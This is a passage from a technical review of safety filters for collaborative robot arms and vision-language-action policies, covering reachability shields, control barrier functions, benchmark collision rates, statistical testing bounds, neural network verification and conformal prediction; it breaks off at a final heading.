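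**The shield assumes that the sensors find everyone, within a known error and delay.** Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system. If a shelf hides a second person from the sensors, the shield treats the space as empty and the arm moves at full speed. A measurement slightly later than the assumed maximum delay is less serious, because a hand can have moved only a little way outside the space that the shield checked. A barrier filter has the same weakness. If it overestimates the distance to a wall by 3 cm, the arm can press 3 cm into the wall. Hobbs and colleagues recommend separate monitors for missing signals and implausible values, which would detect a dead sensor but not a hidden person.

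Both shields assume that nobody moves faster than a set speed. The 2022 shield used 2 m/s, ISO's figure for a reaching hand, but SARA shield uses the walking figure of 1.6 m/s. After 0.3 s, a hand reaching at 2 m/s could therefore be 12 cm outside the space that SARA shield checked. The contact limits also assume that the person doesn't move into the robot hard enough to add to the impact. If a hand moving at 1.6 m/s met a robot arm coming the other way at 0.48 m/s, the impact would have about 19 times the energy of one in which only the arm was moving.

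SARA shield relies on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. If the gripper holds a 2 kg item that nobody entered in the model, an arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg carries almost 50% more energy than the shield calculates. Worn brakes make the real stopping path longer than the verified one. The shield also needs a map of every surface that could trap someone. If somebody moves a carton without updating the map, the shield may classify a hand in front of the carton wall as free to move away, and allow an edged tool 0.375 J instead of 0.02 J.

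With a barrier filter, small errors can push the machine only a limited distance past the safe boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the machine stays within a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. In the wall example, if the arm drifts toward the wall 0.02 m/s faster than commanded, it can end up at most 1 cm past the boundary. The designer can therefore set the boundary 1 cm farther from the wall.

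The inductive safety argument holds only if the robot always has a safe state available. Standstill is supposed to be that state, but an arm that stops with a hand pinned beneath it keeps pressing. SARA shield limits the initial impact, and a separate reaction has to relieve the sustained force. In the force tests, a sensor on the tool triggered that reaction within 100 ms. An airplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly a safe circle instead. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. A humanoid in mid-step has no equally simple option, and Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work.

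### Choosing between the two filters

Both kinds of filter are fast enough for a robot arm. SARA shield took 0.41 ms per check on average on an ordinary processor, well within the real robot's 6 ms control cycle. A barrier filter with one condition needs only a few multiplications. The hard part is finding a function h that accounts for the arm's joints, its motor limits and the people nearby, which Hobbs and colleagues note can become unmanageable for complex machines. A filter that simulates the machine's stopping path avoids this problem, and engineers can adapt it to a new payload by changing a number. But its predictions become less accurate the longer the machine takes to stop.

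Hobbs and colleagues compared switching filters with barrier filters on a simulated vehicle that kept accelerating toward an obstacle. The switching filters went from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filters slowed the vehicle gradually and kept it slightly farther from the obstacle. Reachability is usually the more cautious method around people because it allows for every movement a person could make. A plain barrier filter uses only the person's current position, unless the designer includes the person's speed in the barrier condition, as Parma and colleagues did with the separation formula.

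Either filter can leave the arm stuck. Suppose the policy sends the arm straight toward a carton behind a post. A barrier filter removes the part of the command that points at the post. Here that is the whole command, so the arm stops in front of the post even though it could have gone around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such unwanted resting points, as well as loops in which the machine circles forever. A reachability shield stops the arm when a person is in the way and keeps it stopped until they move, even if they lean on the bench for ten minutes.

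The policy has to plan any detour, because the filter doesn't. Thumm and Althoff's policy received the positions of the person's head and wrists, so it could learn to go around them. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how often a shield had to correct a policy in a simulation with a person. The shield intervened on up to 7.5% of steps early in training and 2.5% later. Replacing risky actions before they triggered the braking trajectory cut this to about 0.25%, with no loss of performance.

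A designer can use both filters on one machine. On the packing arm, a barrier filter would suit the bench and the carton wall, whose positions are known, and a reachability shield would suit the folder's hands. The rated speed cap and force limit should stay in place beneath both filters, because a proof of safety covers the filter's method but not a crashed computer, a coding error or a blocked camera.

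## How filters have performed on vision-language-action robots

Every filter described so far needs the position of whatever the arm has to avoid. A vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't supply that position, because it turns images directly into movements without producing a list of objects.

Suppose someone tells the packing arm to put the tea in the carton. The filter has to work out from the images what is on the bench, where each object is, and which ones the arm should touch. If it counts the tea as an obstacle, the arm can't pick it up. But the tea does become an obstacle if the next instruction is to pack the jam.

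VLAs also plan a short batch of movements, often ten or more, before using a new image. If the filter changes the third movement, the rest of the batch starts from a different position than the policy planned for. The next image may then look unlike anything in the policy's training data.

### How often unfiltered models break the rules

Filters matter because VLAs don't reliably avoid collisions by themselves. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLAs on 60 simulated tasks. The robot had to grasp objects by a safe part, work with a simulated person, reach around clutter on a table, or steer around a hand holding something. A run ended in failure if the robot touched a forbidden object or gripped too hard.

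Cui and colleagues first trained all eight models on collision-free demonstrations from a set of 19,664. Average success still ranged from about 8% for OpenVLA to 64% for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5's success rate varied by task, from 88.7% on one level of the tasks with a person to 35.3% when it had to grasp objects lying at unfamiliar angles.

Many of those failures were harmless. The robot hesitated, wandered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong bowl. The collision rates separate them from the dangerous failures. Without training on the benchmark, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, in 80.3%. Training on demonstrations without obstacles lowered the rates only to 60.3% and 64.0%. With the full set of demonstrations, the two models collided in 10.0% and 11.7% of runs on the hardest level of steering around a hand.

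Training on the right examples therefore helps a lot, but the robot still hit a hand or the object in it in one run out of ten, which is far too often. A conventional motion planner that received the exact position of everything had no collisions on the same level and finished 87% of the runs, so a robot that knew where the hand was could usually find a way around it.

A fifth set of tasks covers harmful instructions, as the ASIMOV benchmarks do. Cui and colleagues tested two other models on these tasks, which judge from a picture whether an instruction is safe but don't move a robot. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions, 40% of those that hid a physical hazard and 20% of the subtlest traps. RynnBrain refused 56%, 72% and 36% of the same three groups. A filter that keeps the arm a safe distance from objects can't make up for these failures, because an arm can carry out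 a harmful instruction without bumping into anything.

### One obstacle, one ellipsoid

The first filter to put a control barrier function (CBF) behind a VLA was AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *VLSA*. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
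2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its outline into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the center as probable errors, and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the main cluster of the rest.
4. The barrier filter keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the gripper, while changing the VLA's commands as little as possible.

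To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a separate benchmark from LIBERO-Safety, though both derive from the same parent. Each of its 32 simulated scenes has an obstacle either close to the target or across the arm's path, and is run 50 times. With π0.5 as the policy, AEGIS cut the share of runs with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%.

With the filter, task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. The unfiltered arm often knocked over the obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy sometimes failed to recover.

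The AEGIS paper attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misjudged the obstacle's position, or the step that discards stray points also removed part of the obstacle. Some collisions involved parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't guard.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that applies the constraints while the model is still generating its movements, rather than correcting a command afterward. On one of SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks, this method had collisions in 16% of runs and succeeded in 86%, while AEGIS had collisions in 25% and succeeded in 80%. The comparison somewhat favors the newer method because it evidently had longer to finish. It averaged more than 300 steps on half of the scenes,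 whereas the unfiltered policy ran out of time at 300.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS uses its vision-language model only once, at the start of a run, because the model is too slow to use at every step. If the milk carton then moves, the filter keeps protecting the carton's original position.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by reading the target from the VLA itself. VLAs contain many attention heads, small components that weigh which parts of the input matter for the next output. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 that concentrates on whatever object the arm is heading for. Their filter, KNOWS, checks that head at every step, which takes 0.8 ms, and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out in the head's attention, KNOWS treats all of them as obstacles.

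A simpler filter, which received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it, did better than KNOWS when obstacles were still, with collisions in 21% of runs against 27%. When obstacles moved, the simpler filter was hardly better than no filter at all, with collisions in 71% of runs against 76%, while KNOWS stayed at 27%.

KNOWS has a weakness that these figures don't capture. If the policy mistakes a hand for a carton flap and reaches for it, the attention head would presumably point to the hand, and the filter would then take the hand off its list of obstacles.

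*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the naming step from AEGIS but then follows the object with optical flow, a lightweight method that tracks small patches from one video frame to the next. The filter updates the position of the obstacle's ellipsoid every quarter of a second. It also guards more of the robot, with five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm. Guarding the extra links cut collisions with still obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%.

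Across six patterns of obstacle motion, the complete filter cut the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, and task success stayed at about 62%. SafeLIBERO counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if something other than the robot pushed it. The rate of collisions in which the robot itself touched the obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

When no command satisfies all the constraints, the multi-link filter sends the policy's original command to the motors, whereas KNOWS commands a stop. The multi-link filter's choice would be hard to defend in a safety function, because it leaves the arm unfiltered in the tightest spots, where filtering is most needed.

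### The whole arm and what it carries

A gripper can avoid a bottle while the long box it holds knocks the bottle off the table. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that covers the whole arm and the object it holds, without naming any obstacle.

The software uses depth sensors to divide the space around the robot into small cells and mark each as free or occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The same equation describes how a stretched membrane bulges under pressure. The solution is zero on every surface and rises smoothly away from it, so it can serve directly as the barrier function h. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm. When the gripper grasps an object, the software adds points for that object too.

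On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA cut the collision rate from 76.9% to 8.8%, the lowest of any filter covered here. Without the extra points for the held object, the rate rose to 23.3%, so those points accounted for most of the improvement over earlier filters.

Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own rules, which gave it the true identity of the obstacle. Its collision rate was 27.0%, three times that of VLPSA, but it finished more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision was almost the same, 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for VLPSA. When VLPSA prevented a collision, it often kept the robot from finishing the task as well, which is worthwhile near a person but not near a cardboard box.

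In the table, "Runs" is the number of runs with the filter on. The KNOWS rows are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Filter and study | Setting | Runs | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| KNOWS, Park and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 1,600 | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
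| KNOWS, Park and colleagues | Simulation, moving obstacles | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Multi-link, Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulation, still obstacles | 1,600 | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Multi-link, Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulation, moving obstacles | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
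| Multi-link, Agarwal and Raghunathan | Real arm, moving obstacles | 16 | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |
| Path-consistent, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) | Real arm, hand or model face | 120 | Runs over a calculated limit: 100% → 0% | 79% → 80% |

The simulated rows all use π0.5, but they aren't strictly comparable because Wilkinson and colleagues counted a collision only if visible surfaces overlapped or the obstacle moved without a recorded contact, and they adjusted the test for success. The large drop from left to right within each row is more reliable than small differences between rows.

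### Trials on real arms

There is much less evidence from real robots. Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS on a Franka arm in two tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues had a Franka arm put a banana in a bowl among clutter while a person and a ball got in the way. Both teams report success but don't say how many runs they did. Cui and colleagues show a single example in which a filter steered an arm around a fragile bottle that the arm knocked over without the filter.

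Agarwal and Raghunathan had a small SO-101 arm do four placement tasks, four times each with the filter and four times each without, while someone moved a bottle or box through its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without. If the filter made no difference, a gap that large in its favor would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The filter very probably helps, but with so few runs, the true contact rate when using it could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

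*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, by Römer and colleagues, reports the largest real-robot trial. The trial mainly used diffusion policies, which refine random noise in steps into a batch of movements like those in human demonstrations. One of the policies, SmolVLA, is a VLA. The filter turns the whole batch into one smooth path and runs the same kind of reachability check as SARA shield. When a person could be in the way, it slows or stops the arm without changing the path. The policy receives only images and joint angles, not speed, so its inputs stay normal when the arm slows down.

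The filter was tested on three tasks. In the first, the robot sorted red blocks while a person took the green ones, and no contact with a moving arm was acceptable. In the second, it took blocks from a person's moving hand. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth. The counted runs of this task used a printed face with a hole cut for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

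Without the filter, every run exceeded its limit at some point, and the robot was over the limit 56% of the time on average. The robot counted as over the limit whenever it could have hit someone with too much energy, whether or not it hit anyone. With the filter, none of the 120 runs exceeded its limit, and task success hardly changed.

Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier filter on the sorting task. The robot finished 43% of runs with it and 80% with the path-consistent filter, because swerving away from the person's hand led to positions from which the policy couldn't recover. On SafeLIBERO, by contrast, barrier filters often raised task success. Most of the difference comes from whether the obstacle moves away on its own. An arm that only slows down can wait for a hand to leave, but it would wait forever in front of a bottle. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future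 work.

### Rules written in words

These filters all work by keeping the robot a set distance from things. They can't enforce rules that don't reduce to a distance, such as keeping a cup upright or never putting a heavy tin on the eggs.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that putting a written safety rule in a VLA's instruction can have little effect on the movements it generates. They instead train a separate network that takes in the camera images, the robot's state and the written rule, and estimates how safe a proposed action is under that rule.

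The estimate comes from reachability analysis. Let h(s) be negative in any state s that breaks the rule, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows if the robot takes action a. The value of a state is

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

V is the lower of the present margin, h, and the best margin the robot can still secure from its next step onward. If an arm is 5 cm from a vase and needs 8 cm to stop, h is positive because the arm hasn't touched anything, but V is negative because every available action leads to a collision.

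An engineer could calculate V for a vase, but h is hard to write down for a constraint like "don't leave the cup where it could tip", so the network has to learn V from examples. If the network's score for the policy's action is too low, the filter samples alternative actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

The training needs a judge to decide which states break a rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges, using pictures from a set of 5,000 simulated runs. Almost nine in ten of those runs contained a violation.

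In simulated tasks of moving objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations. It also generalized partly to new rules of the kinds it was trained on, which is promising for a household robot whose owner keeps adding rules. But the filter relies on a learned estimate with no proof of correctness, and the owner has no indication of which new rules it handles badly. The filter also uses π0.5's encoder to process images, so on a robot that runs π0.5, one misread image could cause errors in both the policy and the filter, as with KNOWS. For now, this kind of filter is better suited to protecting fragile objects than to preventing injuries to people.

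### When the positions come from a model

AEGIS had a collision in 31% of runs, even though it has a mathematical proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Neither assumption is guaranteed when a vision-language model picks the obstacle and a detector measures it.

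In Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments with still obstacles, a robot using the multi-link filter collided in 25.2% of runs when the filter relied on its own camera estimates, and in 14.4% when the simulator gave it exact shapes and positions. Perception errors therefore account for roughly two fifths of the collisions. The unguarded elbow and upper arm, the approximate model of how the links move and the gaps between control steps could each explain some of the rest.

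Small errors in locating an obstacle reduce a filter's protection only slightly, but the loss grows quickly as the errors get larger. When Agarwal and Raghunathan moved a stationary obstacle 25 mm away from where the filter had placed it, the filter kept 82% of its benefit. At 50 mm it kept 28%. The filter's typical error in locating obstacles was 21 mm for stationary ones and about 48 mm for moving ones.

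A designer can enlarge the ellipsoids to cover errors of that size. With 5 cm added around each obstacle, two bottles 20 cm apart leave a 10 cm gap for the gripper, so the arm will get stuck more often. A larger margin doesn't help when the system misidentifies the object to avoid. In 6 of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 runs with one pattern of motion, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object.

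Real sensors also cause problems that a simulator's perfect depth readings avoid. VLPSA's cameras and laser scanners detect the robot's own arm, which would freeze if the filter mistook it for an obstacle. The software therefore ignores any reading within a couple of centimeters of the points that represent the arm's surface. A hand already resting on the arm when the filter starts would count as part of the robot.

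These failure rates are far above those of a rated safety function. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot does a 15-second task 240 times an hour, and only one task in 10,000 is as awkward as a SafeLIBERO scene. VLPSA's 8.8% failure rate would then give about 0.002 collisions an hour, some 2,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that PL d allows. The comparison is harsh because most of those collisions would only knock over a bottle, but the gap is wide enough to allow for that.

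### Avoiding contact and limiting its force

Nearly all of these figures record whether the robot touched something, not how hard. In SafeLIBERO, a bottle that shifts by 2 mm counts the same as one that flies off the table. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how far the obstacles moved. The median was 148 mm in unfiltered runs and 32 mm in collisions that happened despite the filter, so the filter made the remaining collisions milder as well as rarer. But nobody can convert the movement of a simulated bottle into the force on a wrist. LIBERO-Safety does check gripper force, though Cui and colleagues don't state the limit.

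Römer and colleagues come closest to ISO's approach. They took the ideas of separation monitoring and of power and force limiting from ISO/TS 15066, and set energy limits of 0.265 J for a free hand, 0.014 J for a pinned one and 0.001 J for an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of 0.36, 0.08 and 0.02 m/s. The free-hand limit is about half the energy a hand absorbs at ISO's threshold for a blunt impact. These limits are calculated, and Römer and colleagues report no measured forces.

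None of the trials on real arms used a force-measuring device to test a filtered VLA or diffusion policy against ISO's contact thresholds. An integrator could run the usual on-site force test with the learned policy and its filter switched on. When Thumm and colleagues tested SARA shield in a similar way, they typed in the position of an imaginary hand. With a VLA, the system would have to locate the hand through its cameras, so the test would also cover perception, the part that fails most often.

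## Testing and verifying the learned policy itself

Filters for VLAs fail mostly because of perception, and they sometimes keep the robot from finishing its task. Neither problem would matter if the policy were safe enough to run without a filter. Evidence that a policy is that safe could come from testing, from a mathematical proof about the network, or from statistics on recorded cases, but at present nearly all of it comes from testing. *LEAP* (2026) points out that developers can judge a VLA's action only by running it on the robot, so they discover an invalid action only after it fails.

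### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If this chance is below 5%, n hours without one rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 2.996/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is about 3/n per hour.

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the highest rate PL d allows, takes three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 125 days for a thousand. If one failure occurs along the way, the upper bound on the failure rate after n hours rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the thousand robots need 198 days. The developer would probably also change the policy in response, which would restart the count.

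Robot trials are far shorter, and most count runs instead of hours. The bound after n clean runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Physical AI* (2026) calculates as 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations in 120 runs with their filter on, which gives a bound of 2.5%. At 240 tasks an hour, that bound would still allow up to six violations an hour.

Better statistics can reduce the testing needed to find out which of two policies is better. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) stops a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and needs up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. It can't shorten the three million hours, because a record with no failures gives no early sign of how rare they are.

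### Updates, new sites and repeated tests

The hours also have to differ enough from one another. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. A thousand arms that pack the same tea at identical benches mostly repeat one test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects, for which the evidence depends on how many objects the robot has handled, not how many runs it has done. If the packing arm has packed 30 products 100,000 times each without a failure, that counts as 30 successes when predicting how it will handle new products, and up to 9.5% of them could still cause trouble.

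After a software update, the operating record is weaker evidence because it was collected with the old policy. Retraining can change a network's response to any scene, and nobody can list the scenes where it has changed. A thousand arms log about 730,000 hours a month, enough to bound the failure rate at four per million hours. A company that updates the policy every month would need more than 4,100 arms to reach the target before each new version.

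Moving to a new site has a similar effect. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance relative to a specific mix of environments, including the objects, lighting, table texture and robot position. If hands were within reach for a tenth of the three million hours, only 300,000 hours are relevant to a site where someone stands at the bench all day, and the bound is ten times higher. The old hours still provide some evidence about the new site, but there is no general formula for how much.

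The comparison with PL d only gives a sense of scale, because even three million clean hours at the right site would not give the policy that rating. Engineers calculate the performance level of a safety-related control system mainly from how often its parts break, whether the circuit tolerates a fault and whether it detects its own faults. A policy can mistake a hand for a carton flap without any part breaking. It will probably make the same mistake whenever a similar scene recurs, so its failure rate depends on how often such scenes occur at the site.

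### Bounding a network's outputs

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual problem as showing that, for a given network, no input in a continuous set produces an output in a specified unsafe set.

Suppose a tiny network sets the packing arm's speed y, in m/s, from its distance x to the carton, in meters:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

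The arm moves at 0.5 m/s until it is half a meter away, then slows in proportion to the distance. The verifier has to prove that y stays below 0.6 m/s for every distance from 0 to 1 m. The simplest approach is to bound each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the 0.6 m/s limit, because the upper bound combines the first term's largest value with the second term's smallest, which never occur at the same distance.

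The verifier can prove the limit by splitting the range at 0.5 m. Below that distance, the second term is zero, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above it, both terms are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Each "max" in the formula is a common type of artificial neuron that is either on or off. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so a verifier can't check them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers for large networks therefore calculate bounds that are always correct but sometimes too loose to settle the question. A query ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

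### Adding the machine's motion

A command can be within its limit and still move the machine toward a collision. To rule out collisions, the verifier needs equations for how the machine moves. It starts with a set of states, bounds the network's commands over that set, calculates every state the machine could reach in the next step, and repeats from those states.

Errors build up with each step. Suppose the arm starts 40 to 50 cm from the carton and the tiny network updates its speed every 0.1 s, with commands from 0.4 to 0.5 m/s. A crude calculation pairs the fastest command with the nearest position and the slowest with the farthest. After one step, it puts the arm 35 to 46 cm away, while the true range is 36 to 45 cm. The calculated range widens by a tenth at each step, while the true range narrows by a tenth. After 11 steps the calculated range includes zero, so the verifier can't exclude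 a collision, although the real arm is still at least 12 cm from the carton.

Better tools track which command goes with which position, so their sets grow more slowly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round of a competition between tools for this kind of problem. The 2025 round had five tools and 12 problems.

### From ACAS Xu to networks with millions of parameters

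The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 learned parameters. Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and picks one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that it should never pick "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

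When researchers first checked ten such rules, a query took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 s each. They proved that the rule held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

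The table shows the best results from the same competition on some larger networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The command stays close to a simple formula | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves very slightly | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 unsettled |
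| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change | 18 proved |

VLAs are larger still. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as VGGNet16. VLAs are also built on transformers, whose internal calculations are harder to bound, so the transformers in the competition were much smaller. Its vision transformers had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and OpenVLA is about 90,000 times the size of the largest. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of 200 queries on these transformers.

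*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a transformer language model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. It certifies this for 40% of samples at a radius of 0.002. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, chosen because it removed every error found in tests, so the result is weaker than a strict proof.

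Writing down a property worth proving may be harder than overcoming the problem of size. An engineer can state a rule for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a hand. Most proofs about image networks therefore cover slight changes to one picture. In the indoor recognition test, the camera moved by about 0.01 mm. A passing forklift would shake the packing arm's camera more than that, and a moving hand changes the picture far more.

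The taxiing controller avoids this problem with a second network that generates the camera image. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on empty taxiways would never produce an image of a person. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise lists scale as a current challenge, along with the limited range of properties that people can express.

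Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. That may be real progress, but the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed queries with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

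### Barrier functions that a network learns

A verifier that follows the machine step by step covers only a limited period. A barrier function can cover all future time, but engineers struggle to write one by hand for a complex machine. They can instead train a neural network to act as the barrier function, which is then called a neural barrier function.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a neural barrier certificate, h, to verify the safety of a machine whose controller is already fixed. Under the sign convention used for the barrier filter, h must be negative in every unsafe state, zero or positive in every state where the machine might start, and increasing over time wherever it is zero.

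Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold at many sample states. The result is only a candidate, since h could be wrong between the samples. Denser sampling doesn't solve this, because the state of a six-jointed arm consists of 12 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, and trying just ten values of each would take a trillion samples. The candidate becomes a certificate only when a verifier proves that the conditions hold for every state in the region.

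One benchmark in the 2026 competition had 12 queries about learned certificates for simple control tasks. The best tools proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks a candidate by dividing the space of states into small regions and calculating bounds on h, and on how fast it can change, in each one. A region passes if the bounds prove the condition, and the candidate fails if they prove a violation. Otherwise the software splits the region in two and tries again. Checking the largest network, which had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 s. An older type of solver ran out of time on that network and took 635 s on a smaller one that the new method checked in 1.7 s. The hardest problem needed three million regions and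 36 minutes.

A developer usually feeds any counterexample back into the training data, retrains the network and verifies it again. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification by training on whole regions instead of single points. Their measure of error reaches zero only if the conditions hold everywhere, so reaching zero proves that they do. The method succeeded on all 13 of their test problems, from each of ten random starting points, in an average of 19 s or less.

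Those problems had two to nine dimensions, and the networks they compared had layers of only five to ten neurons. Both methods also need equations for the machine's motion. Engineers have good equations for an arm's joints, but not for a slipping carton or a person's next movement.

The control barrier functions that Vertovec and colleagues verify show that a safe command exists in every state where h is zero or more. Unlike a certificate for a fixed controller, they do not show that the policy will choose that command, so a filter still has to select it.

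### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to compute a margin that will cover the next error with a chosen probability. It needs no equations describing the machine and treats the network as a black box.

Suppose the packing arm's software predicts where the folder's hand will be 0.3 s later. The designer records 99 predictions, measures how far off each was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With n recordings and an accepted miss rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a miss rate of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 12 cm, the hand will be within 12 cm of the next predicted position with a probability of at least 95%.

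If the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the method to a learned robot policy. A fallback takes over when a batch of movements seems likely to spill a bottle. The designer sets the threshold for this switch so that the chance of accepting a batch that causes a spill is at most α.

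*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a guarantee for whole runs. After N runs with k failures, the probability that a run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If three of 300 runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 2.6%. With no failures, the formula gives the same bound as counting clean runs.

Conformal prediction is therefore limited by the same shortage of data as testing. With 99 recordings, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1%, and guaranteeing one in a million would take 999,999 recordings. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Predictions that are right 95% of the time across ten equally common workers could be right 99% of the time for nine of them and 60% for the tenth, perhaps because that worker moves faster.

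The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling past ones. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that the guarantees fail once conditions change. The robot itself may cause the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that new safety margins alter the control policy, which can alter the errors the margins are meant to cover. For example, if a wider margin makes the packing arm hesitate, the folder may start reaching past it more often.

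Some methods correct for a shift by giving more weight to the recordings that best match the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this requires knowing how likely each case is under the old and new conditions, which is difficult to estimate for high-dimensional data such as camera images. Rahaman and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce data for the new environment and widen the margins to allow for the model's errors. So far they have shown that this works in simulation.

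### What a developer could claim today

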